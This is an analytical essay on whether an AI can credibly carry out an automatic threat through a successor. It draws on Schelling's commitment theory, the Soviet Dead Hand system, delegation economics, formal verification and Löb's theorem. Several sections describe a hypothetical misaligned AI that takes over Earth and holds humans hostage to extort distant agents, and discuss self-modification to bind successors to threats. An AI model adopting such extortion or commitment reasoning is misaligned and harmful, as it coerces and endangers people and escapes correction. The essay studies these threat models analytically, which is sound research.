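# The limits on trusting a successor AI to carry out a threat

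## What an automatic threat is and why it needs a trusted successor

A threat is a demand backed by a harm that the threatener will impose if the target refuses. Imposing that harm is called execution. The threatener can usually still change its mind after a refusal, but when it makes an automatic threat, it arranges beforehand for execution to follow refusal without any further decision on its part.

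The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such arrangements in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), with strikes and massive retaliation among his examples. Unlike a union or a government, an AI might rewrite its own decision-making, or build another AI, so that whatever exists when the target refuses carries out the harm. Anyone judging such a threat has to consider that even if the agent making it is sincere, a different agent may have to act on it.

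### Why a refused threat is not worth carrying out

Suppose the threatener wants something worth 10 to it, and the target would lose 10 by handing it over. The threatener loses 1 by building an executor, meaning whatever it leaves behind to carry out the threat. If the executor carries out the threat, the target loses 40 and the threatener loses another 2, because doing harm uses up effort and resources. The units are arbitrary, and all later examples use the same figures.

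| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The target concedes | gains 10 | loses 10 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and execution follows | loses 2 | loses 40 |
| The threatener builds an executor (on top of any of the above) | loses 1 | 0 |

Without the executor, the game has two steps. The target answers, and if it refuses, the threatener decides whether to execute the threat. Game theorists solve such a game from the last step backward. By then the target has already refused, so the threatener can no longer gain the 10. It loses 2 if it executes and nothing if it walks away. A threatener that considers only what its choice can still change therefore walks away. The target can follow the same reasoning, so it expects no punishment for refusing, and it refuses.

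The 40 never enters into it. Raise it to 4,000 and the target still refuses, because it does not expect the harm to come.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes this in standard game theory terms. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, but some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules these out by requiring each player's plan to make sense at every point the game could reach. Carrying out a one-off threat fails that requirement. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches a matching result in a model where the threatener cannot bind itself. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the threat extracts nothing. The threat can work only if carrying it out would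 benefit the threatener, and even then its success depends on whether the threatener can repeat it after being paid.

The problem is general. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if a promise or threat is valuable only because it influences someone else's choice, there is no general reason to want to keep it once that choice has been made.

People do carry out threats even when doing so hurts them. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Human players typically reject unfair splits, which the Effective Altruism Foundation treats as equivalent to executing a one-off threat. It adds that AI systems trained among other agents might pick up similar habits. A threatener that expects to make more threats later may also follow through for the sake of its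 reputation. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that following through makes future threats more credible but also makes other agents less willing to cooperate, and Baumann expects the balance to be bad for the threatener in most cases. A calculating agent with a single threat to make, and no audience for it, needs another way to make that threat credible.

### Removing one's own choice

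Schelling's answer is commitment, which means fixing now what one will do later, even if one would then prefer to do something else. The threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat, before or after the target refuses, but it does have an incentive to bind itself to do so, because it achieves its goal by making the threat, not by inflicting the harm.

His clearest example is a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 won't convince a seller who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 if it pays more than $16,000. The buyer gains by making one of its own options worse, because paying more than $16,000 is now a bad deal and the seller can see that by looking at the bet.

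A threatener can do the same by removing the option of walking away, or by making that option worse for itself than carrying out the threat. Reasoning backward from the end then gives the opposite result. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat. The target therefore expects to lose 40 by refusing and 10 by conceding, so it concedes. If the commitment works, the threatener never has to carry out the threat and lose 2, which is Schelling's point that "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

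He borrows the legal phrase "last clear chance", which describes the position of whichever party can still prevent an accident. The threatener wants the other side to be in that position, and a commitment puts them there. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves the last clear chance with the other driver, provided the other driver realises that he can't stop.

Making a threat automatic works as a tactic only if the target knows about the commitment. A kidnapper who can't reach the family can't expect a ransom. A target may therefore deter a threat by making itself unreachable before the threatener commits.

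A second weakness, which bears directly on successors, is that whoever holds a commitment may be persuaded to release it. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Schelling also considers handing a threat over to an agent whose salary or business reputation depends on carrying it out, and who bears none of the further consequences. As he says, this shifts the incentive, but the target may be able to bargain with the agent. Myerson raises a parallel difficulty about the state. If courts make commitments binding, we still have to explain why the officials do their part.

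### Threats that no one sends

So far, the target has been able to hear the demand and inspect the commitment. Some writers on AI consider cases where it can do neither. They start from acausal trade. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* entry describes this as a speculative form of cooperation between agents that cannot affect or communicate with each other, but can predict each other's decisions well enough to act for mutual benefit. An acausal threat is the hostile version, in which a target that gives in does so because it has reasoned about what the threatener would do.

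In the hypothetical case that matters most here, a misaligned AI, one whose aims go badly against its developers' intentions, has seized power on Earth and holds surviving humans hostage. Another powerful agent, out of the AI's reach, cares about humans. It might be an alien civilisation, or the descendants of humans in another branch of a quantum multiverse where AI development went better. The AI's policy is to harm its captives unless the distant agent devotes some of its resources to what the AI wants.

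AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt briefly discusses such threats in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt suggests that an AI that has taken over might spare people partly because other agents (aliens or acausal trading partners) could compensate it for doing so. Because those agents would care what happens to people, an AI could also threaten them by threatening to harm people. Greenblatt therefore lists threats among the possible motives for harming humans, whether the AI makes the threat itself or another system compensates it for carrying one out, and expects the result to be worse than death for those involved. Greenblatt does not think this is likely, and gives all active motives for killing humans, including threats, a combined chance of roughly 8% of causing many deaths if a takeover happens.

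In *Back to the Future*, Turchin imagines much the same bargain, in which an AI offers not to torture simulated people in return for another AI's resources. Turchin thinks this would most likely work only if both AIs shared one physical world, and is less likely to work acausally. The best-known acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who did not help to create it. As far as Turchin knows, it has influenced nobody. The LessWrong writer Raemon goes further in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) and argues that acausal extortion does not work on humans. The hostage case needs a target that could at least attempt the prediction, such as another advanced AI.

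It differs from Schelling's cases in two ways. Without a message, the target cannot see the bet, the locked steering wheel or the signed instructions, and has to infer them. The threatener cannot observe a refusal and has to infer that too.

The other feature is the order of events. Schelling's threatener commits before the target answers, but in the hostage case the answer may be settled before the AI has built anything. Suppose the distant civilisation adopted a rule long ago that it never concedes anything for hostages, and the AI works this out soon after taking power. The target has then already refused, in the only sense available. The AI is at the last step of the game, and to maintain its threat it would have to use resources to build an executor whose only job is to carry out the threat at a further loss. An agent that weighs only the effects of its acts has no reason to do that,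 because nothing it builds can affect the target. Schelling wrote of a similar situation that if the target has already committed itself, the threatener cannot deter it and can only make the mutual disaster certain.

### From "will I do it?" to "will what I build do it?"

People who expect an AI to be better than a human at committing to a threat usually argue that it can change parts of itself that a human cannot. A person who swears revenge can still reconsider. The Effective Altruism Foundation raises the possibility that advanced AI systems will be fairly transparent to one another and able to modify themselves or construct sophisticated commitment devices. On this view, an AI could remove the code that lets it reconsider, or build an agent that never had such code.

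David Matolcsi's proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) relies on this ability for a benign purpose. A successful future civilisation would run simulations of worlds in which a misaligned AI takes over, and reward the simulated AIs that treat humans well. To earn the reward, an AI must, before it becomes much smarter, modify its own code to commit itself never to harm the humans. This commitment is a promise rather than a threat, but it binds the AI in the same way. The simulators would also check whether the AI did a good job of binding "itself and its successors", because a commitment that held only for its present version would not protect the humans for long.

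A successor here is any agent that another agent builds to pursue its goals, including the builder's own later, modified self. An AI that keeps improving itself therefore has a successor even if it never set out to make one. This means that a threatener's knowledge of its own resolve tells it little about whether the threat will be carried out. It has to know what its successor will do, and that successor may be more capable than it is, may face circumstances it did not foresee, and may build successors in turn. The problem is worse when the threat can only be carried out long after the dispute has ended. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a threatener may then struggle to demonstrate commitment, and that tricks such as carrying out part of the harm early are no use.

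The original credibility problem also applies to the successor. If it has the threatener's goals plus an instruction to carry out the threat, then by those goals, following the instruction after a refusal loses 2 and gains nothing. A successor that can examine its own design will notice this. An agent is reflectively stable if, after such an examination, it does not want to change its design. An agent that regards its instruction to carry out the threat as a defect is not reflectively stable, and if it can edit itself, it has a motive to remove the instruction.

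An automatic threat needs more than one stable agent if that agent will later build another. In tiling, each agent approves building a next agent with the same key properties, without end, like identical tiles laid across a floor. The instruction to carry out the threat must be among the properties that every agent passes on.

Value drift is unintended change in what an agent aims at as it learns, as others retrain it, or as a newer agent replaces it. Matolcsi gives a human example in the comments on their own post, explaining why they want to commit now to paying for the simulations. Today Matolcsi fears for friends and family and would gladly trade away a few planets to save them. A million years from now, with everyone safe, Matolcsi might have become a total utilitarian, who counts only the sum of welfare, and might think the planets wasted. Wei Dai replies that nothing people can do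 today would bind those later selves, just as an adult will ignore a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi grants that the commitment is not strictly binding but still expects to honour it. An AI's successors could be bound more tightly than that, or they could change far more than a person does.

Before any of this comes up, the threatener may not need binding in the first place. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that two standard formulations of decision theory cannot describe an ideal procedure for artificial systems to approximate, and an agent that reasons in some other way might execute without any device to force it. Someone assessing an automatic threat therefore has six things to check, in this order:

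1. What is to carry out the threat: a simple device, a delegate with its own interests, or a full successor?
2. What can the threatener prove about that executor's future conduct, and do the known ways around the limits of such proofs help?
3. Does the agent need binding at all, or would its decision theory (updateless decision theory is the main candidate) lead it to execute anyway?
4. How likely is the commitment to survive learning, retraining, self-modification and replacement?
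5. Can the target know that the successor will act, especially if no message passes between them?
6. If execution is less than certain, or might follow even a concession, what is the threat still worth to the threatener?

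## Identifying what is to carry out the threat

The claim that the executor will carry out the threat combines three claims. The first, recognition, is that the executor will recognise a refusal and not mistake anything else for one. The second, action, is that it will then act. The third, persistence, is that it will still be able and disposed to do both when the target refuses, despite any repairs, upgrades, retraining or replacement since the threatener built it.

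Recognition, action and persistence can each fail while the other two hold. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast fails at recognition, although its siren works. A hired enforcer who sees that the target has refused, but takes a bribe and does nothing, fails at action. An AI that would have carried out the threat on its first day fails at persistence if engineers retrain it a year later for other work.

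Harm follows a refusal only if recognition, action and persistence all hold, so the chances of failure compound. If recognition has a 0.9 chance of holding, and action and persistence each have the same chance given that those before it hold, the probability of harm after a refusal is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. This probability is the threat's execution reliability, q. The executor can also mistake a concession for a refusal and harm a target that conceded. The probability of harm despite a concession is the false execution rate, f. A claim that the executor never hesitates concerns only action, so it doesn't establish either q or f.

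### A device with a trigger

The simplest thing that could carry out a threat is a machine that does harm when its sensors give a certain reading. Its great advantage is that people can inspect it. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, notes that a mechanism can be simple enough for outsiders to see unambiguously how it works. Companies make similar commitments when they sink money irreversibly into one strategy, as do armies when they mobilise troops that would cost too much to recall.

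The closest thing to a real automatic threat is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to launch its missiles in retaliation even if a first strike killed its leaders. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details.

In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station could then order a launch by itself. Its instruments monitored communications with the general staff and watched for nuclear explosions nearby. If communications failed and the instruments detected explosions, the station would compose a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away. Rockets carrying radio transmitters would record the order there and launch themselves.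 During a flight of about half an hour over the missile fields, they would signal the missiles below to fire, without help from local crews. The Soviets rehearsed this in November 1984, when a communications rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

The instruments in that chain detect silence and explosions, not an enemy attack as such, and some other disaster might conceivably cause both. Requiring both signals, and requiring the general staff to switch the system on beforehand, makes an accidental launch less likely. But each extra condition also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack. On Blair's account, if a strike had landed before the general staff sent its message, the station would have had no power to launch anything.

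Warning systems make mistakes. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as weather anomalies have led to mistaken near-launches under nuclear deterrence. In the best-known false alarm, in September 1983, Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, apparently because sunlight reflecting off high clouds had fooled the sensors. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. His job was to report warnings, not to launch missiles, so it is debatable how close the incident came to war. Still, if a device had been wired directly to those satellites, no person would have been there to question the warning. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch with Perimeter was impossible to know, though clearly higher in a crisis.

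Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and that the rest ran by itself. Gizmodo Australia describes a person in a spherical underground bunker who could launch the whole arsenal, which suggests that the decision was that person's. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a hobbyist wiki page and so weaker evidence than Blair's interviews, the original design was fully automatic. The same page reports that Yarynich, one of the developers, believed the system also guarded against hasty decisions based on unverified information. If the person in the bunker had a real choice, then Perimeter was a human delegate aided by machinery, and whether it would act depended on that person's state of mind.

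A machine of this kind can't reconsider, but its persistence still depends on upkeep, and whoever maintains it can stop. Blair reported, for example, that Russia was spending lavishly on modernising Perimeter to keep it on alert.

Leskelä's main objection is that a device "doesn't remove the intelligent agent from the equation". The agent that installs the device may have arranged a way to defect later. For instance, it might keep control of the data that reach the sensor and feed in a false report that the target has conceded. Perimeter shows a milder form of the problem. The generals still had a choice, but they made it earlier, when they decided whether to switch the system on. An AI that can build a doomsday device can presumably also build a way around it, and someone who inspects only the device will not find that workaround.

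Leskelä also doubts that simple devices could represent most interesting agreements. Threats require less of such devices, and Leskelä thinks "dumber mechanisms" suit destructive threats well. But the builder still has to choose the trigger, and it is more likely to choose badly if it understands the other parties poorly.

### A delegate with different incentives

The United States relied on human commanders for the same emergency. Blair describes how, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had the authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national authorities and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. These conditions resemble Perimeter's. A commander, however, can question an odd reading, as Petrov did. A commander can also decide that retaliation no longer serves any purpose, which is the reasoning an automatic threat is supposed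 to prevent.

Economists have studied strategic delegation, in which a principal appoints another person as an agent whose incentives differ from the principal's, so that the agent willingly does what the principal would not. Leskelä traces the formal idea to Vickers (1985), who added a stage, before the game itself, in which principals appoint their agents. The standard example comes from Fershtman and Judd (1987), who studied firms that pay managers for sales as well as profit.

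Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product. Each unit costs 40 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units on the market. The firms choose their output at the same time. If both owners maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each firm earns 400.

Now A's owner hires a manager whose pay depends five-eighths on profit and three-eighths on sales revenue, and shows B the contract. Costs enter only the profit part of the manager's pay, so the manager treats a unit as costing five-eighths of 40, which is 25, and therefore wants to produce more. B can work this out, and its best reply is to cut its own output to 15 units. The manager produces 30.

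| Who sets output | A makes | B makes | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both owners | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| A's manager and B's owner | 30 | 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| Both firms' managers | 24 | 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |

A's owner gains 50 by hiring a manager who doesn't maximise A's profit. Once B has cut back to 15, the owner would prefer to make 22.5 units and earn about 506, but the manager makes 30 because the contract rewards it. B would not have cut back if it had expected the owner to step in at that point. The manager therefore does for the owner what an executor is supposed to do for a threatener.

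In the last row, both owners use the trick. Each does best by basing three-tenths of the manager's pay on revenue, and both firms make less profit than if neither had hired a manager. A threatener faces the same risk, because a target can appoint its own delegate who is rewarded for never giving in.

All this assumes that B sees the contract and believes it will stay in force. Leskelä cites a warning from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2019) that committing delegates to their new incentives must itself already be credible. In the threat from the previous section, the target loses 10 by conceding and 40 if the threat is executed. Suppose the threatener sets aside a fee of 3 for executing, and the delegate bears the effort of 2. The delegate gains 1 by executing, so it executes. But the target can bargain with the delegate, as Schelling warned, and might buy it off for little more than 1, far less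 than the 10 it would lose by conceding, although a shrewd delegate would hold out for more. The threatener also has a reason to interfere. After a refusal, it would rather pay the delegate 2 to stand down than lose the whole fee of 3, and the delegate would rather take the 2 than gain 1 by executing.

A delegate can be as good as a person at recognizing when to carry out the threat, but whether it acts depends on nobody making it a better offer. Its commitment also lasts only as long as its contract, which the principal and delegate can agree to cancel unless the law or a third party stops them.

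An AI delegate could in principle value carrying out the threat as an end in itself, and then no bribe would stop it. The hard part would be showing that it really has this value. Leskelä points out that a delegate that differs from its principal only in its incentives may be no more transparent than the principal was. One remedy would be to train a delegate for a single negotiation and let outsiders watch the training. But acting on the outcome in the world would presumably still take a more generally capable agent.

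### A successor that can judge

Some demands are too complicated for a sensor or a narrow delegate to check. Suppose the threatener demands that a rival give up a line of research. The rival might stop publicly but continue in secret, stop for only a year, or hand the work to an ally. Deciding whether the rival has complied then takes investigation and judgement, which a full successor, with abilities like its maker's or better, could supply. It could also repair its own equipment and resist sabotage, which a radio station cannot do.

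A successor that can see through a fake concession is also harder to trust to act and persist, because it can consider whether carrying out the threat would still do any good. It may find ways to satisfy the wording of its instructions without doing the harm. Its maker may be no better than an outsider at predicting what it will do, even if the two have similar minds.

According to Leskelä, early writing on AI safety often pictured advanced AIs with elegant designs that could read one another's source code and perhaps even merge their goals. Leskelä thinks this picture fits badly with AI that comes from large-scale training rather than an understanding of how thought works. Such systems could be as opaque to each other as human brains are. They might even understand each other less well than humans do, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to dealing with one another.

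Besides devices and delegates, the survey considers several ways to make a complex agent's commitments believable.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | A mind that others can read, or code that they can check | An agent may have changed something in its surroundings before it opened itself to inspection |
| Central arbitrator | A system far more capable than the agents whose intentions it checks | It costs a great deal to run, and a large network may baffle even a much stronger system |
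| Web of trust | Some pairs of agents that already trust each other, through shared parts or shared history | Such links exist mostly by luck |
| Reputation | Repeated dealings, or a record that others can see | Honesty when little is at stake is weak evidence about conduct when everything is |
| Values or decision rules | An agent that cares about keeping its commitments | Outsiders cannot see that it cares, unless its history reveals it |

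In a web of trust, if A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a common history, then A and C could check their agreements through B. Reputation looks like the weakest reason to trust an executor that has to act long after the dispute, because the stakes may be highest at the very end, when few or no later dealings remain in which good faith could be rewarded.

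Leskelä uses the nematode worm *C. elegans* to show how far a capable reader can be from understanding a mind. Researchers know how the worm's 302 neurons connect but still mostly can't explain its behaviour. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, the forum version of the survey, doubts the comparison, because researchers don't know the strengths of those connections. An AI that inspects another AI could know both the wiring and the strengths. The commenter thinks examining a large neural network may turn out to be easier than hiding intentions inside one, and adds that an agent could sometimes make a credible commitment by binding itself, perhaps through a blockchain, to use one particular network, so that later self-modification would not matter.

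This is a serious objection to Leskelä's pessimism. Another commenter proposes inspecting the other network by copying it, placing the copy in invented situations, and seeing whether it betrays anyone. This test is unreliable if the network can tell an invented refusal from a real one, because it may treat them differently. Freezing the network does help with persistence, but it also stops the network from learning. If the refusal comes decades later, the network will have to recognise it in a world that its training never covered. Someone also has to keep the network running and connected to whatever does the harm.

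### What a proof can certify about an executor

Inspection and testing leave room for doubt. Formal verification aims to remove that doubt by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking every step. Until recently this was too slow for most software. Proving properties of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

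AI has changed how much work formal verification takes. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see whether it breaks. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

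A fuzz test tries many inputs but can still miss the one that causes a failure. Anthropic and Theorem restated what each test checked for as a property of the compiled program, and Claude wrote a proof that the property holds for every input up to a limit. Rocq, a separate proof-checking program, then checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude or read them line by line. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software") mentions a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Ordinary testing could easily run for years without finding it.

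The guarantee covers only 239 entry points into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed memory budget, and they use a mathematical model in place of the Linux operating system. The libraries may have other bugs.

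Proofs can also show more than the absence of crashes. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches a written specification. A threatener with a simple device could hope for a similar proof that the control program sends the order to carry out the threat when the sensor gives a certain reading.

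Such a proof would cover little beyond the program's part in carrying out the threat. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, software engineer Keles (2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have verified and what they assumed. In the Anthropic and Theorem work, for example, the models of the processor and of Linux have to be right. The layers underneath can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzzed a verified compression library and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the proof language on which the library depended. A proof about a control program does not show that the sensor works, that the weapon fires, or that the sensor reading means refusal.

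For a successor built on a neural network, the gap between verifying its code and knowing what it will do is much wider. The code multiplies large arrays of numbers and passes the results on. Engineers could prove that it multiplies correctly and never crashes, and still learn nothing about whether the network will carry out a threat. That depends on the network's weights, billions of numbers that training has adjusted and that no programmer chose one by one to express an aim.

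A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that before an AI can verify an ordinary application, someone must formally specify how it should behave. "For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally" is exact enough. "The network does harm whenever the target has refused, and never otherwise" becomes exact only once someone defines refusal for every input the network might receive. Anyone with that definition could build it into a device and would hardly need the network's judgement.

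Cryptography can now certify a large network's identity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that proves that a specific language model generated a specific reply. The operator first commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and can then attach a proof to each reply. The developers tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) took up about 19 MB, and a checker could verify it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes roughly 72 times the normal amount of computing per GPU.

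This makes the forum commenter's fixed network more practical, because an outsider could confirm that the network now answering is the one the threatener committed to. That is evidence that the same network is still in place when it replies. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will run that network tomorrow, or show what the network would do if the target refused.

### Why better judgement is harder to verify

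A threatener therefore can't pick an executor that is best on every count, because executors that can handle more situations are harder to prove things about. A sensor's trigger is crude enough to state in a theorem. A successor is useful because it handles cases that nobody could specify beforehand, so nobody can state a theorem that covers them. This trade-off holds for the kinds of proof that exist now, but it isn't strict. A badly built device can be both limited and hard to understand, and research on interpreting neural networks may make capable systems easier to check.

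Combining a successor with a verified device helps somewhat. The successor could decide whether the target has refused, and the device could act on the verdict. A proof could show that the device follows the verdict, but the verdict would be as hard to check as before. The combination is better at preventing false execution. If the demand is for a payment, a verified lock could block the harm whenever a valid receipt exists, whatever the successor concludes. This would keep f low without anyone having to understand the successor, provided the successor could not remove the lock.

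How much judgement an executor needs depends largely on the demand. A demand for payment into a named account by a fixed date needs very little, so a device might do, and an assessor can ask to see its trigger and wiring. A demand to abandon research needs far more. The hostage case from the previous section needs the most, because a sensor would have nothing to detect. The executor would have to judge by reasoning about a distant civilisation, so the threat would need a full successor. Any proof of the successor's conduct would have to cover that reasoning. Writing the successor as readable code instead of training it would avoid the problem of opaque weights, but its maker would then face the limit set by Löb's theorem, a result in logic that restricts how far a reasoner can prove the reliability of another as strong as itself.

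## Checking by proof that a successor will comply

If the threatener writes its successor as readable code, it can test the code, but every test leaves some chance of a mistake, and those chances accumulate as one successor builds another. If each handover has an independent 1% chance of losing the commitment, the commitment has about a 37% chance of lasting through a hundred handovers. In the forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues along these lines for looking at proofs instead. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, a hundred proven handovers are no riskier than one.

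The post announced a paper that Yudkowsky wrote with Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They ask whether an agent can prove, before building a successor, that the successor will serve the same goal. The most straightforward way to set up such a proof fails because of Löb's theorem.

### A parent, an offspring and one rule for acting

In the model, a parent agent, A1, decides whether to build an offspring, A0. The numbers count down, so A1's own maker would be A2. Both agents pursue the same goal, G, and reason in the same formal system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for the arithmetic of whole numbers. A computer can check whether a string of symbols is a proof in T.

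An action is acceptable if it either achieves G or leaves everything important unchanged, and OK(b) means that action b is acceptable. Each agent may act only after it has proved that its action is acceptable, and A0's proof must be in T.

To apply this to a threat, let G be the goal that a target suffers the penalty if it has refused. Launching a missile is then acceptable if the target refused and the missile works, but not if the target conceded. Leaving the missile in its silo is also acceptable, because it changes nothing.

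Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 needs a proof that it is acceptable. The natural proof goes like this:

1. A0 takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T of OK(b). A1 can establish this from A0's design, for instance by checking that A0's motors stay off until a proof checker has accepted a proof.
2. So for any action b that A0 takes, there is a proof in T of OK(b).
3. So for any action b that A0 takes, OK(b) is true.
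4. If A0 takes no action at all, nothing important changes.
5. So building A0 leads either to G or to no important change.

The problem is the move from step 2, that a proof exists, to step 3, that its conclusion is true. To make that move, A1 has to assume that T is sound, meaning that whatever T proves is true. Although A1 already relies on T for every decision, it acts only on proofs in T, so it would have to prove T's soundness within T.

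Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, restates the difficulty using the example of a machine that builds an assistant to find proofs for it. The assistant reasons in the same system as the machine and reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs. The machine knows that the assistant follows the rules perfectly, but it still can't act on the report, which establishes only that a proof exists. If the assistant hands over the proof, the machine can act after checking it line by line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out. The machine has the same problem with its own reasoning. It may have a short proof that some enormous proof exists, but be unable to act because writing out the enormous proof would take too long.

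The threatener, A1, can't have its successor's proofs checked in advance, the way Rocq checked Claude's software proofs. The successor, A0, will find its proofs only after the target has refused, and by then A1 may no longer exist.

### Löb's theorem

□P means "there is a proof of P in T". Then □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true", and T is sound if every statement of this form is true. Löb's theorem is that T can prove □P → P only if T can already prove P, so a consistent T cannot prove all of these statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes how the logician Martin Löb found this while working on a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. Löb proved the theorem for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and it also holds for consistent systems that extend those axioms.

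The proof needs three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves P, then T also proves □P.
- (b) T proves that if □(P → Q), then □P → □Q. In other words, T can follow how two proofs join to make a third.
- (c) T proves □P → □□P. If there is a proof of P, then there is also a proof that there is one.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's diagonalization lemma gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → P), where ↔ means each side implies the other. L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P."

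Now assume that T proves □P → P. The table shows how a proof of P follows.

| Step | T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | One half of L's definition |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Step 1 and fact (a) |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Step 2 and fact (b) |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Step 3 and fact (b) again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Fact (c) |
| 6 | □L → □P | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | The assumption |
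| 8 | □L → P | Steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Step 8 and the other half of L's definition |
| 10 | □L | Step 9 and fact (a) |
| 11 | P | Steps 8 and 10 |

Steps 1 to 6 work for any P, true or false. The assumption enters only at step 7, and from there four short steps prove P, whatever P is.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. So a consistent T can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

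For the threatener, let P be OK(b), where b is launching at a target that has conceded. Suppose T proves □OK(b) → OK(b), as it would if A1 could prove that all A0's proofs are trustworthy. By Löb's theorem, T then proves OK(b). A0 acts on proofs in T, so it would be allowed to launch even though the target has conceded. A1 can't avoid this by adding an axiom that whatever the enlarged system proves is true, because the enlarged system would then prove every statement, and an agent using it would approve every action.

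So for any action, A1 can infer "this is acceptable" from "A0 has proved that this is acceptable" only if A1 could have proved it acceptable without A0. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. An AI that gets better at mathematics still faces it, because Löb's theorem limits which proofs exist, however quickly the AI can find them.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the logics that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers commonly use to describe knowledge and belief. These logics have rules that match facts (a) to (c). If they also allow sentences like L, their ordinary assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to a contradiction. The paper offers two replacements designed to avoid this.

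### A line of successors that runs out

A1 can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. Let T+1 be T together with axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T+1 can take the step from 2 to 3 for a successor that reasons in T, but not for one that reasons in T+1, because the new axioms cover only T.

Each handover therefore uses up a level. A threatener that starts at T+3 can build a successor at T+2, which can build one at T+1, which can build one at T. If T is the weakest system that can do the job, the handovers end there. Starting at one of the infinite levels that logicians define doesn't allow endless handovers, because any sequence of steps down from such a level reaches the bottom after finitely many steps.

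The later agents can prove less. A standard example is a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, a branching monster that grows new heads after each cut. The hydra always dies eventually, whatever cuts the player makes. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. Peano arithmetic with added axioms stating that its theorems are true can prove the general result. A successor may therefore be faster and better informed than its parent and still be unable to prove something its parent could.

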